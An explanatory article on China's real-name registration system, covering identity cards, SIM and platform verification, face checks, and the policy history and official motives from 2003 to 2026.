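# Real-name registration in China and the use of face scans to verify identity

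## What must people in China prove about themselves to get online?

Real-name registration in China is the duty to give one's legal identity to a service provider before using its service. It applies to phone lines, internet access, domain names and any service through which people publish or send messages. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, in the English of CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), puts the burden on the company, which must ask each user for true identity information and must turn away anyone who does not give it. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents.)

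The article does not specify how users must prove their identity. They usually do so at a phone shop, where they present an identity card and, since December 2019, must also pass a face scan. Online services then rely largely on the phone number. Users can still show other users an invented name.

### The identity card

Li Na, a hypothetical resident of Changzhi, a city in Shanxi province, has just turned 16. She has three months to apply for a resident identity card at the police station where her household is registered, and the police take her portrait and fingerprints there, according to the Changzhi government's guide for applicants, *居民身份证申、换、补领办理服务指南*. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, runs the identity card system. The police therefore have her face on file before she registers with any phone company or website.

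Her card carries an 18-character number that stays with her for life. The format comes from a national standard, 国家质量技术监督局's *公民身份号码* (1999), whose English title is *Citizen identification number*. Six digits give the district of the holder's registered household, eight the date of birth, and three a sequence number that separates people born in the same district on the same day, odd for men and even for women. The last character is a check on the rest. The standard's own example is a woman born in Chaoyang District, Beijing, on 31 December 1949:

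110105 19491231 002 X

To get the X, one multiplies each of the first 17 digits by a fixed weight (7 for the first, 9 for the second, 10 for the third, and so on) and adds the products, which here total 167. The last character must bring the total to a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Adding 10 makes 177, which is 16 × 11 + 1, so the last character is 10, written as the Roman numeral X.

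The check character only catches typing errors. Anyone who knows the formula can make up a number that passes. A real person's number is also easy to guess. A stranger who knows a woman's birthday and home district has at most 500 sequence numbers to try, and can calculate the final character for each.

The card itself is harder to fake. It shows the holder's name, sex, ethnicity, date of birth, address, number and photo, and much of this is also stored on a chip inside. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Appearance of the second-generation Resident Identity Card (RIC)* (2011) cites a Shenzhen police official who told a local newspaper that only the police can write to the chip. An authorised reader displays the holder's details if the card is genuine and a blank screen if it is forged. The Board understood in 2011 that fingerprints had not been added to the chip. The Ministry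 of Public Security's *Specifications for machine-Readable information in resident identity card* now lists a fingerprint file, along with files for text, photo and added address.

A card reader doesn't check whether a genuine card belongs to the person holding it. Chinese law forbids people to lend, rent out or transfer their identity cards, a ban that the MPS and seven other departments restated in 2016, according to the law firm Hunton. Whoever inspects the card is supposed to look at the photo, but photos can become outdated because cards last ten or twenty years for most younger adults and never expire for people who get one after 45. The Beijing government's *中华人民共和国居民身份证要求*, a sheet on using the card as proof in official business, tells people whose looks have changed a lot to get a new card or bring a valid temporary one.

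### From the card to a phone number

At 19, Li Na moves to another city and buys a SIM card. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates phone companies. Its basic rule, the *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* (2013, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project), requires the company to inspect her identity document and record its type and number, along with the name and address on it. If she refuses to show one, or presents a forged card or someone else's, the company must not connect her.

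Both Chinese citizens and foreigners can register a SIM card. The real-name rule accepts Chinese identity cards, passports, military identity cards, household registration booklets, and the travel permits of people from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Someone can buy a SIM for a friend by showing both people's documents. A business can register a line with its licence if the employee handling the purchase also shows an identity document.

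The phone company now holds a file that links her legal identity to her number. It must keep the file while she is a customer and for two years afterwards. Staff may not leak it, sell it or use it for anything other than providing the service. A company that breaks these duties faces a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $4,400, unless the breach also falls under a law with heavier penalties. MIIT and its provincial offices may enter the company's premises and demand its records to check whether it is registering people properly.

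### From the phone number to an account

Li Na next opens a social media account, which falls under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content and personal data. The platform asks for her phone number and texts her a code, which she types back. Some apps skip the code. Instead, China Mobile confirms directly to the app that the number a user has entered matches the SIM in use, according to the *China Mobile Number Verification Case Study* (2025) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Apps have a commercial reason to use this method, since early figures showed more than twice as many people completing the step.

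Either way, the platform learns only that she controls a certain phone number. That can be enough, because the phone company has a record linking the number to her name. *A Deep Dive into China's Network ID Proposal*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, counts a phone number as part of a user's "real-name information".

A platform that wants more than a phone number can also ask for a user's name and identity number and check whether all three belong to the same person. Tencent Cloud's *PhoneVerification* and Alibaba Cloud's *ID Verification:MOBILE_3META* both do this, the latter using what Alibaba calls an authoritative data source. A user can also verify her identity with an internet ID, which the Ministry of Public Security has issued to applicants under rules in force since July 2025. The platform then receives a code in place of her name and identity number.

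Different parties now hold different information about Li Na. Her followers see the name she picked, such as "Autumn River". The platform has the phone number linked to Autumn River, and her legal name if it asked for one. The phone company knows whose number it is but has no particular reason to know about Autumn River. The police hold her identity record, including the portrait.

Investigators can follow the same path backwards. They can get a poster's phone number from the platform, use it to get an identity number from the phone company, and look that number up in police files. In CSET's translation, Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state security agencies technical support and assistance when these agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. The article does not itself require a court order. Article 23 requires operators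 to keep network logs for at least six months, so investigators can also trace a user from the time and place of a connection.

Tracing a post through a phone number leads to the person who registered the number. That person usually wrote the post, but not always. A mother may have bought the SIM her son uses, an employer may own the line, or a thief may have both the phone and the password.

### How anonymous is Autumn River?

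People argue about whether China has "abolished anonymity", and the word covers conditions that are worth keeping apart.

A writer is untraceable if no company or authority holds a record that links the words to the person. Someone who leaves a leaflet on a train is nearly untraceable. A writer is traceable under a pseudonym if readers see only a chosen name but a company or authority can find the legal one. A writer is publicly named if their legal name appears next to the post.

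Chinese rules ordinarily let people use traceable pseudonyms online. Users may choose their own account names and pictures, within limits on content, as long as the provider has properly registered them. Under this arrangement, called "back-end real name", the provider and the state can learn who a user is, but the public cannot. But in October 2023, Weibo, Douyin, WeChat and other large platforms announced that they would display the legal names of users with more than 500,000 followers. Several platforms also show the province from which a user is posting. This reveals much less than a name, but the user cannot switch it off.

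Traceable pseudonyms also exist outside China. Lee and Liu (2016), in *Real-Name Registration Rules and the Fading Digital Anonymity in China*, note that most internet users anywhere are only "traceably" anonymous, since an internet provider can normally link a network address to a paying customer. In the United States, someone harmed by an anonymous writer can sue a "John Doe", the stand-in name for an unknown defendant, to try to unmask the writer. Lee and Liu describe these suits as a compromise between anonymity and accountability.

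A network address may lead to a household, an office or a café with forty customers, and someone still has to work out who was at the keyboard. Chinese registration links a national identity number to the line or account before its owner has written anything, and it does so for everybody, whether or not they are suspected of something. Lee and Liu write that real-name rules thoroughly eliminate online anonymity. That description fits untraceable speech, at least where companies enforce the rules, but it fits pseudonyms less well, because Autumn River's neighbours, colleagues and readers still do not know who she is. People with access to the files can find out, which is what matters to someone who fears the police more than the neighbours.

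### Checking a number, checking a face, searching for a face

Three kinds of check recur wherever Chinese services verify identity, and they answer different questions.

A name-and-number check tests whether a name and an identity number belong together in official records. With Tencent Cloud's *IdCardVerification*, an app sends the name and number as text and receives "match" or "mismatch", or an error code if the number has a wrong check digit or no record exists. The check doesn't involve a face, so it cannot show who typed the details. If Li Na's cousin enters Li Na's name and number, the check correctly returns a match.

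Checking a picture does not always solve that problem. Tencent Cloud's *CheckIdCardInformation* compares the portrait printed on a card with the photo in the official database. This detects a card with a forged picture, but the cousin would still pass with Li Na's genuine card.

Face verification is meant to stop the cousin from passing as Li Na. It is a one-to-one comparison, in which software checks a user's claim to be a particular person against one reference photo. SUBMAIL's *Factor/idcard_faceauthentic*, the manual for a commercial service, describes the usual form. The app submits a name, an identity number and a picture of a face, and the service compares the picture with the police photo on file for that number. Chinese telecom rules call this 人像比对, "portrait comparison". The cousin should fail this check unless she holds up a photo of Li Na, so the service also needs liveness detection,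 which tests whether the camera sees a living person and not a photo, a mask or a video.

Face identification is used to find out who someone is without that person first claiming an identity. For example, when a camera films an unknown pedestrian crossing on a red light, software can run a one-to-many comparison, searching a database for the most similar faces. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *The use of computerized identity verification and facial recognition technology* collects press reports of both identification and verification in daily life in China, from buying a mobile phone to catching suspects and shaming jaywalkers. Journalists tend to call both "facial recognition", though a person at a phone counter knows that a check is taking place and the pedestrian may not.

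A system that is very good at confirming that Li Na is Li Na can still be unreliable at picking her out of the whole population, because a search involves many more comparisons. Suppose that software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. In verification, an impostor who tries once has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. In a search of a billion faces, the same software returns about 1,000 wrong people for a single photo, so somebody has to narrow the list by other means.

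The face scan for a SIM card is a form of verification. The customer presents an ID card to show who she is, and the software checks whether her face matches it.

However, a picture can be used for purposes other than the one it was taken for. If a phone company keeps the images from the counter with the customers' names, it has the labelled faces that a one-to-many search requires. Police could in principle search that collection with a later photo of an unknown person and get a name and phone number. They already hold a portrait of every cardholder, but the shop's image would be more recent, taken on a known date and already linked to a working phone number.

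## How did real-name rules spread from internet cafés to every phone number?

Chinese authorities created two sets of real-name rules, one for the internet and one for phones, and for years neither worked well. The internet rules began in cafés in 2003 and spread to students, bloggers, news readers and microbloggers one group at a time. The phone rules began in 2010. In January 2017 MIIT announced that every phone user in the country had registered, and from then on most websites could meet their own real-name requirement by asking for a phone number.

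### Cafés, campuses and chat groups

In 2002 Li Xiguang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that the national legislature ban anonymity online. The idea caused an uproar, and Li later called such a ban very unrealistic, legally and technically. The first real-name rule covered only internet cafés, where many people went online and a network address did not identify them. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) is a US government body that monitors human rights there. Its *China Requires Real Names, Identification Numbers To Post Comments Online* (2009) relays a *New York Times* account that in 2003 the government ordered cafés to make customers show identity cards. Customers also had to sign in under their legal names and apply for a swipe card. Officials said that this would keep minors out and help fight crime.

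Enforcement depended on café owners, who lost money whenever they turned someone away. The authorities tried to build a system for local police to register and check café customers, but Lee and Liu report that it failed because the cafés did not cooperate.

Real-name rules were easier to enforce at universities. In 2004 the Ministry of Education told universities to introduce real names on campus networks, which mainly affected bulletin boards, the text forums where students and outsiders talked. By March 2005 several major universities, led by Tsinghua with its Shuimu board, had turned their boards into internal forums for registered members. The rule held because universities already knew who their students were and ran the networks they used, and because the ministry made real names part of its audits.

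Also in 2005, the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, required everyone who ran a website, including private individuals, to file a valid document number with it. Telecom regulators said they would take unfiled sites offline after 30 June and close them permanently if the owners had not filed by 10 July. The ministry could enforce this through the companies that hosted the sites. The rule required forum owners, but not visitors, to identify themselves.

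In July 2005 police in the southern city of Shenzhen began a three-month clean-up of online forums and chat services. Tencent, which has its headquarters there and ran QQ, the country's largest instant-messaging service, announced on 20 July that it would register the creators and administrators of QQ groups under their real names. The police registered bulletin-board moderators and checked their identity numbers. CECC describes the Shenzhen order more broadly, as a real-name system for chatrooms, bulletin boards, news groups and messaging, but Tencent's announcement covered only the people who ran groups, not ordinary members.

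Real-name rules for online games developed separately. In August 2005 the culture and information ministries proposed identity-card logins for games in which players advance by killing one another, so that companies could shut out minors. A central government notice in 2007 extended real-name registration to all online games, according to Lee and Liu.

### Blogs, Hangzhou and a secret order

The early rules mostly covered people who were easy to find, such as students and site owners. Bloggers were harder to find, but in October 2006 the Ministry of Information Industry proposed that all of them register their real names. The Internet Society of China, which is affiliated with the ministry, promoted the plan, and by March 2007 the press was treating it as settled.

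Blog companies said they could not carry it out, and the government backed away. Lee and Liu write that the Beijing city government's own scheme for bloggers failed in 2006 after protests from users, the news media and technology companies, and that officials in Xiamen, on the south-east coast, had similar problems. The Internet Society's earlier draft standard for email, from 2004, would have had providers collect customers' real details, but the version that took effect in March 2006 only required the registration of mail servers' network addresses.

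Some delegates to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, wanted a real-name law. MIIT replied in August 2008 that a "limited" real-name system was the direction for the future, but no law followed.

Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, then tried to introduce its own real-name rule. Its local legislature adopted a regulation, which the city issued in April 2009, requiring people to give their true identities to post online or play online games. The regulation was due to take effect in May. According to CECC, 78 percent of respondents to a large QQ survey did not support it, and on 19 May the state news agency Xinhua reported that the city had shelved it.

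An online poll of this kind mostly reaches keen internet users, who had the most to lose from real-name rules. Lee and Liu cite two surveys that found majority support for real names, one in Shanghai by the scholar Zhao Yawen and one by the semi-official China Internet Network Information Center, while polls on sites such as Sina found majority opposition. Whatever the wider public thought, the Hangzhou regulation met opposition from the people it would have bound.

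The public did not know about the next order, so there was no public fight over it. In late July 2009 the State Council Information Office, which then supervised online news, reportedly told news websites to collect a real name and identity card number from each new user who wanted to comment. The order did not apply to blogs, forums or the sites of official outlets such as Xinhua, and it seems to have exempted people who already had accounts.

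CECC could not find the text of the order but found that several portals, including Sohu, NetEase and MSN, appeared to be following it. The Hong Kong newspaper *Ta Kung Pao* reported the order and took the story down a few days later. Editors at a mainland paper said they had dropped their own article after being warned that the order was a state secret. In September the Information Office reportedly denied that a "real name system" existed but acknowledged that users had to register to comment. There is therefore better evidence that portals changed their sign-up forms than of what the government ordered.

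### Microblogs and the 2012 Decision

News comments soon mattered less than microblogs, the short public posts that Sina's Weibo made popular. China had 250 million microblog users at the end of 2011, almost four times as many as a year earlier and about half of the country's internet users.

On 16 December 2011 Beijing's city government issued trial rules for microblog companies in the capital. According to CECC's *Chinese Authorities Implement Real Name Microblog Regulations* (2012), Article 9 required users to register with real identity information, and companies had to prevent fake accounts, check content and report suspected crimes to the police. Shanghai, Tianjin, Guangzhou and Shenzhen reportedly copied the rules within weeks.

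These were local rules, as Hangzhou's had been, but they reached much further. The four companies that served most of the country's microbloggers, Sina, Sohu, NetEase and Tencent, were all based in Beijing or in Guangdong province, which includes Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The companies set a deadline of 16 March 2012, after which users who had not registered would be able to read posts but not write or forward them.

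Unregistered users went on posting after the deadline. In a 2012 filing to American regulators, Sina said it had not yet put the scheme in place, citing its users' habits, the nature of microblogging and unclear instructions. It warned investors that the authorities might shut it down for this, but they did not. Lee and Liu suggest the government was lenient because checking so many people was bound to take a long time, and because it may not have wanted microblog traffic to collapse.

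On 28 December 2012 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws between the full legislature's annual meetings, turned the scattered real-name rules into a national duty. *National People's Congress Standing Committee Decision Concerning Strengthening Network Information Protection* (DigiChina, 2012) has twelve articles, most of which deal with personal data and unwanted advertising. For example, they forbid people to steal or sell personal information and require companies to get consent before collecting it.

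Article 6 of the Decision requires companies to obtain users' real identity information when signing an agreement or confirming that they will provide the service. The rule covers companies that connect websites, supply landlines or mobile phones, or let people publish information. Regulators could warn or fine a company that broke the Decision, revoke its licence, close its website and ban the responsible staff from the business.

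The Decision took effect on the day it was adopted, so opponents had no time to campaign before it came into force, unlike in Hangzhou. But it did not specify the size of the fines or how companies should check the information users gave them. A website that asked for a name and received a false one could argue that it had complied with Article 6.

In March 2013 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the internet content regulator to have a registration system working by July 2014, but they missed the deadline. In August 2014, new rules extended real-name registration to messaging apps such as WeChat. That November, officials had 29 websites sign a pledge to register commenters under their real identities.

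The CAC went further in February 2015 with rules on account names, which barred "illegal or unhealthy" content from the names and pictures that users chose to show. Article 5 also required companies to authenticate users' identities, rather than just collect them, before letting them register for blogs, microblogs, messaging, forums or news comments. Most companies still had no cheap way to do this. In January 2016, Lee and Liu called enforcement "far from satisfactory".

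### Putting a name to every phone number

MIIT began its first attempt to register phone users on 1 September 2010. Hunton (2013) cites unofficial media reports that the ministry used internal rules for this. New customers had to show identification when they bought a SIM card, and existing customers had two to three years to register.

China had more than 800 million mobile users in June 2010, and over 320 million of them had not registered. Many people bought prepaid cards from newsstands and roadside shops. Some of these sellers received urgent notices to stop selling the cards until they had procedures and training in place, but MIIT had not published a unified set of national rules for them to follow. As far as Hunton could tell, registration was still incomplete by the spring of 2013.

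The 2012 Decision gave MIIT the legal basis it had lacked. The ministry published a draft in April 2013 and adopted the final version, Order No. 25, in June. The order took effect on 1 September and covers landlines, mobile phones and data cards for laptops, which no earlier regulation had covered.

Li Na's visit to the phone shop followed the order's basic procedure. The rest of the DigiChina text is largely about supervision. A phone company is responsible for the dealers who sell for it, and it must train its staff and inspect its own registration work at least once a year. If staff photocopy an identity card, they must write the company's name, the purpose and the date on the copy, which makes the copy harder to reuse.

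Shop staff could meet the duty in Order No. 25 to "inspect" a document by looking at it. The order does not require shops to use an electronic card reader, check the details with the police or compare the customer's face with the card.

The order also put little pressure on people who already had a phone. Under Article 20, companies had to contact customers with missing details and offer them convenient ways to register, without adding to the customers' obligations. It set no deadline for finishing this work and did not require companies to disconnect customers who failed to respond. The draft had required registration when a customer added a new service to an existing line, but the ministry removed this from the final text. A customer who kept the same number and changed nothing could stay unregistered for a long time.

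According to MIIT, 99.1 percent of new phone customers had registered by February 2014, but only 82.4 percent of all customers had, which left more than one line in six without a registered user. The high rate among new customers suggests that shops were asking for documents, but those documents may not have belonged to the people using the phones. This weakness was one reason face checks were later introduced.

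The authorities dealt with new SIM cards first. MIIT, the MPS and the agency that regulated businesses announced a one-year campaign against "black cards", SIMs that investigators could not trace to their real users. Lee and Liu describe how, from 1 September 2015, shops had to check each buyer's identity card with an electronic reader. This made forged identity cards harder to use, but not borrowed or stolen ones.

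MIIT then turned to the old numbers. In September 2015 it told phone companies to have 90 percent of all their users registered by the end of the year. In May 2016 it raised the target to 95 percent and required everyone to be registered by 30 June 2017. This time customers faced a penalty, as companies were to contact unregistered users by call, text message or letter, suspend service for those who did not respond, and finally cut them off.

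The ministry had particular trouble with "virtual operators", companies that resell capacity on the big three phone networks. Their numbers began with 170 or 171, and lax checks had let many fraudsters buy them anonymously. In April 2016 MIIT gave these companies one month to re-register customers who had given false details or none.

In August 2016 Xu Yuyu, an 18-year-old from Shandong province who was about to start university, died after phone scammers took 9,900 yuan meant for her tuition. The case caused national outrage, but the registration drive was already under way. MIIT had been pursuing old numbers since 2015 and had set the June 2017 deadline three months before she died. In instructions on telecom fraud dated 7 November 2016, the ministry told companies to reach 100 percent registration by the end of that year, six months ahead of the earlier deadline. The outrage is a likely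 reason for the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, since MIIT was already tightening its rules against phone fraud that spring.

In January 2017 MIIT announced that, by its own count, 120 million people had registered existing numbers during 2016 and all phone users were now registered. Even if some of the registered identities were false, websites could now assume that almost any Chinese phone number was linked to a named customer.

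### The Cybersecurity Law and the rules of 2017

The legislature passed a broader law, the Cybersecurity Law, on 7 November 2016, the same day as MIIT's fraud instructions. The vote was 154 to none with one abstention, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows Chinese legislation. The law took effect on 1 June 2017.

Article 24 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which DigiChina's translation gives in full, repeated the real-name duty from the 2012 Decision and extended it to domain names and instant messaging. It also required companies to refuse service to users who did not provide their identity, a requirement missing from the Decision. The article's second paragraph committed the state to supporting secure and convenient ways to prove identity electronically, an idea that returned years later with the internet ID.

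The legislature amended the law in October 2025, moving this duty from Article 24 to Article 26 as of 1 January 2026. Article 24 now covers the security of network products.

The penalties are now in Article 64 of CSET's translation. Regulators first order a company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they must fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,400 to $74,000) and may suspend its business, close its site or app, or revoke its licence. The managers and staff directly responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum company fine is more than sixteen times the highest fine in Order No. 25, but the threat of losing its licence matters far more to a firm of Tencent's size.

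Large websites changed their sign-up rules as the law came into force. In May 2017 the search company Baidu told users they would need a real-name account from 1 June and asked them to verify a mobile number. New users could no longer sign up with just an email address. The question-and-answer site Zhihu said it would introduce real-name checks gradually. The video site Bilibili told its users that from 29 September they could not upload, comment or send private messages until they linked a phone number.

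The CAC then released four regulations within two weeks that specified how the law applied to different kinds of service (Sacks and Triolo, 2017, *Shrinking Anonymity in Chinese Cyberspace*).

| CAC regulation | Released | Who had to register | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 25 August 2017 | Users of forums and message boards (Article 8) | Sites must deny service to people who do not register |
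| Comments | 25 August 2017 | People who comment or reply on news and social media (Article 9) | Companies rate users, and the ratings affect which services they can use |
| Public accounts | 7 September 2017 | Holders of public accounts, who give their organisation, identity document and phone number (Article 6) | Companies rate accounts |
| Group chats | 7 September 2017 | Users of online groups (Articles 6 and 7) | Companies rate groups, and group owners are liable for violations |

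All four regulations kept the requirement that users give platforms their real names, though they did not have to display them. The comment rules also required websites to review comments on news before publishing them. The only public resistance that Sacks and Triolo found came from owners of group chats, who threatened to delete their groups rather than be liable for what other members wrote. Objections to registration itself had stopped the Hangzhou rule eight years earlier, but this time they had little visible effect.

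MIIT completed the set with rules on domain names, which took effect on 1 November 2017.

### Why the early attempts collapsed and the later ones held

One difference was that a national rule puts all domestic companies in the same position. If Hangzhou's websites had asked for identity numbers, their users could have moved to sites in Beijing that did not. Lee and Liu identify the fear of losing customers to rivals by complying early as a main reason why internet companies delayed.

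National backing did not guarantee that a rule would be carried out, however. In 2009 the central government ordered computer makers to install a filtering program called Green Dam on every machine sold in China, but it gave up after internet users and foreign business groups objected. The 2012 Decision was national legislation, but for several years many companies did not fully carry it out.

The burden on websites explains more of that delay. Before 2017, a website that tried to follow the rules had to collect its users' identity numbers, check them, and protect them from theft. Sina had about 300 million microblog accounts in early 2012. Users could get past a weak check with made-up numbers, and a strict one would have driven many of them away. Once the phone companies had registered their customers, a website could rely on the companies' records instead. The notices from Baidu and Bilibili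 fit this explanation, since both asked ordinary users in China for a phone number.

Phone companies also had more power over their customers than blog hosts did. A blogger who disliked registration could stop blogging, but few people could give up the number their family, employer and bank used to reach them, so the threat of disconnection was hard to ignore.

Chinese users could not easily avoid the rules by moving to a foreign service either, because China already blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. In South Korea, which introduced real-name rules for websites in 2007, YouTube avoided them by redirecting users to its international site. China's own internet companies worked mainly in the domestic market and needed the government's goodwill to stay in business.

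Those companies had also become less opposed to real-name registration. Sacks and Triolo note that Tencent and Alibaba put forward their own real-name proposals in 2014. Both ran payment services, which must identify their customers, and new rules for payment companies required Alipay, the service in Alibaba's group, to register users under their real names from July 2016. People who had linked a bank account to WeChat or Alipay had already provided much of the information that the real-name rules were meant to collect. Sacks and Triolo also expected stricter enforcement because the CAC, a powerful regulator, backed the new rules and needed early successes under the Cybersecurity Law.

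It is hard to separate the effects of phone registration and the law, because registration reached its target in January 2017 and the law took effect that June. The law threatened companies with penalties, and registered phone numbers gave them an affordable way to comply. The years after the 2012 Decision suggest that without a cheap way to check identities, companies would have kept making excuses like Sina's despite their legal duty.

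### Visible locations, public names and AI services

The rules up to 2017 concerned what companies and the state could find out about users, while some later measures changed what other users can see. In 2022 several platforms, including Zhihu, Bilibili and the video app Douyin, announced that they would use IP addresses to show each user's province, or the country or region for people abroad. If a user complains about a hospital in Shanxi, readers can now see whether that user seems to be there.

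On 31 October 2023, nine platforms, including competitors such as Douyin and Kuaishou, announced that they would display the legal names of account holders with more than 500,000 followers. Companies that compete for popular writers and performers would have little reason to do this together without official encouragement. The measure affects only a small share of accounts, but the legal names of their holders are no longer visible only to the platform.

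In November 2025 the authorities reportedly extended registration to AI services in a document that requires companies to have users sign up with a phone number or national identity number. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law lists services for publishing information and sending messages. Someone who asks a chatbot a private question is arguably doing neither, so a separate requirement removes any doubt that these services must register their users.

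Nearly all of these rules put the main burden on companies. On 31 January 2026, the MPS proposed putting more of it on individuals when it published the draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law for public comment, with itself as the lead agency. The draft would make it an offence to open accounts with false identity documents, and it would restrict the sharing of phone lines, internet connections and accounts. Offenders could face fines and up to 15 days in detention, and agencies could blacklist them and have companies restrict their access to services. Companies would also have to verify users again after unusual account activity. They could limit or end service for users who failed the check, but would restore it for those who later passed.

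## Was the aim to end online anonymity?

Chinese officials set out to end users' anonymity towards the authorities, but they let most users stay anonymous to one another. Their stated reasons included preventing fraud and protecting children, and some of the rules fit those reasons well. But the rules on comments, forums and microblogs are hard to explain unless officials also wanted more control over what people said about public affairs.

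Writers who think China meant to abolish online anonymity often quote Hu Qiheng and Wang Chen. Most of them take both quotations from secondary sources, and Hu's remark is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Hu Qiheng and "no anonymity"

Hu chaired the Internet Society of China, which promoted registration for bloggers. According to Lee and Liu, she said the government's goal was to "achieve a state of 'no anonymity' in cyberspace". They took this from Kenneth Geers's 2011 book, *Strategic Cyber Security*. Geers puts only the words "no anonymity" in quotation marks, and the rest of the sentence is his own. He had used the phrase earlier in a paper for a hacker conference (Geers, 2007), and he gives no source for it in either work.

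Both times, Geers was writing about IPv6, a newer standard for internet addresses. Hu discussed the subject with the *International Herald Tribune* in March 2006, while she was in Paris for an internet workshop. In an extract on China Digital Times (2006), a site that follows the Chinese internet, she complained that "there is now anonymity for criminals on the Internet in China" and said that China's next-generation network would "give everyone a unique identity on the Internet". This interview is probably the source of "no anonymity", though Geers does not cite it.

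The older standard has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so many devices have to share one. IPv6 has enough for every device to have its own. Sunbelt Blog's *China loves IP6* explained at the time that software could build the second half of an IPv6 address from a device's hardware number, making the device recognisable across networks. Somebody would still have to connect the device to its owner. Hu was therefore talking about tracing machines, and we can learn little from her remark about why people were made to register their names.

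According to 88 Bar's *multiple meanings of IPv6 in China*, the newspaper reported that Hu defined internet crime broadly, to include acts against the interests of the Chinese government. The "criminals" she wanted to trace could therefore include political opponents. But this definition is a reporter's paraphrase, and Hu's society did not make the law.

### What Wang Chen told the legislature

Wang Chen's words carry more weight because in 2010 he ran the State Council Information Office and was also a deputy director of the Communist Party's propaganda department. On 29 April he spoke to the legislature's Standing Committee about the internet. The press reported his cautious statement that the government was "exploring an identity authentication system" for bulletin boards. According to the Internet Governance Project's *China real name registration required in online bulletins* (2010),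 observers took this as the first official announcement of its kind, and Wang's office had reportedly denied seven months earlier that a real-name system existed.

In July 2010 Human Rights in China, a New York group, published a much fuller text of the speech. JURIST's *China looks to increase Internet regulation, decrease anonymity* (2010) reports that the full speech had appeared online on 4 May, that a shorter version that didn't mention the identity requirements followed the next day, and that officials then apparently took the speech down altogether.

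Chang (2010), in *China seeks to reduce Internet users' anonymity*, quotes the main promise from the full text, to "make the Internet real name system a reality as soon as possible". Wang also wanted to register mobile phone users nationwide and then gradually extend registration to online interaction. The gaps he wanted to close included ways to post comments or get information anonymously. Someone who only reads a website cannot defame or defraud anybody, so worries about abuse do not explain why the state should know who is reading.

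In the passage JURIST quotes, Wang discusses forum identities alongside approval for services that affect "ideological security" and measures against harmful information from abroad. He presents registration as part of controlling content.

Lee and Liu, relying on a report by a US congressional commission, write that Wang wanted a system that "reduced or eliminated" anonymity. Wang's published words clearly support "reduced", but they don't show that he meant to stop people from going by invented names among other users.

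Digital Trends' *China eyes cracking down on anonymity as Green Dam washes out* cautioned that the remarks were not official policy. That was fair in July 2010, but phone registration began that September and microblog registration the year after, so the speech now seems to have described actual plans. Human Rights in China thought officials had cut the remarks because they feared the plan would be unpopular, which was a reasonable fear after the Hangzhou rule failed in 2009.

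### The reasons officials gave

Much of the official case was that people would behave better online if they had to answer for what they did, and that this would reduce "Internet violence", a Chinese term for mass online abuse. Yang Junzuo, who ran the Internet Society's committee on industry self-discipline, said that real names would reduce fraud and libel and so help build a "harmonious Internet ecology".

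The other stated reasons changed from one rule to the next. For internet cafés, officials cited minors and crime. The preamble to the 2012 Decision lists information security, the lawful rights of citizens and organisations, national security and the public interest. When registration was extended to messaging apps in 2014, pro-government commentators also cited terrorism, pornography and violence.

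For microblogs, the main reason was to stop rumours from spreading. Wang defended the new rules on those grounds in January 2012, according to *You Name It, We Lost It*, a report by the news agency IPS. Microblogging, he said, "covers a wide population and can mobilise people". According to a translation on China Digital Times, he also complained that it helped to spread "irrational voices and negative public opinion". These concerns cover more than false reports, such as one of a poisoned water supply, which would worry any government. Negative opinion can be accurate, and people can just as easily mobilise over a real scandal.

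Supporters outside government sometimes put the case more bluntly. "Who is most afraid of a real-name Internet?" asked a writer whose article the *People's Daily* website reprinted in 2005. The writer's answer was a few people who cursed others, posted pornography or spread "reactionary speech" (CECC's translation, *Don't Sing Out of Tune With the Internet Real Name Registration System*, 2005). "Reactionary" is a political label for opposition to Communist rule, so even this supporter's list of people who would suffer from the policy included political opponents.

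Di and Yue (2010), in *The Debate Over Internet Anonymity*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, also noted that *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *The Huffington Post* were considering changing their policies on reader comments. So unease about anonymous abuse was not limited to China. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because someone who dislikes a newspaper's policy can comment elsewhere, and the newspaper has no police to enforce it.

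The official case is strongest when an anonymous stranger has harmed someone. If an enemy anonymously posts a woman's home address online, she loses her own privacy and cannot sue because she doesn't know who did it. Lee and Liu accept that anonymity can do this kind of damage, but they reply that governments without real-name rules also find troublemakers, using records that internet companies keep anyway, so registering everybody in advance needs further justification. South Korea's Constitutional Court made a similar point when it struck down that country's real-name rule. The reply is weaker when the records lead only to a crowded café, and Chinese officials could fairly say that registration closes that gap. But they have not explained why the gap is serious enough to justify registering everyone.

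### Li Xiguang's ban and the public argument

*Internet real-name system in China*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that Tsinghua professor Li Xiguang proposed a ban on anonymity in 2002 while talking about journalism reform. A Chinese opinion piece, translated by CECC as *"Real Name Internet System" Trial Implemented* (2005), dates the proposal to 2003 and mentions a discussion in the late 1990s that had little influence.

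Li later backed away from his proposal on practical grounds, which left open whether anonymity was worth having. The proposal isn't good evidence of what the government wanted, since he held no office that could carry it out. But it shows that people were discussing a complete ban on online anonymity before most of the rules existed, and the rules that followed did not go that far.

For a while the authorities allowed debate over real-name registration. In August 2005 the *People's Daily* website published a page linking to almost a dozen articles for and against it, according to CECC. The doubters included Yu Guofu, a legal consultant to the Internet Society of China itself. When the plan to register bloggers leaked in 2006, it angered commercial newspapers as well as internet users, according to China Media Project's *Chinese media criticize proposed identification system for weblogs in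 China* (2006).

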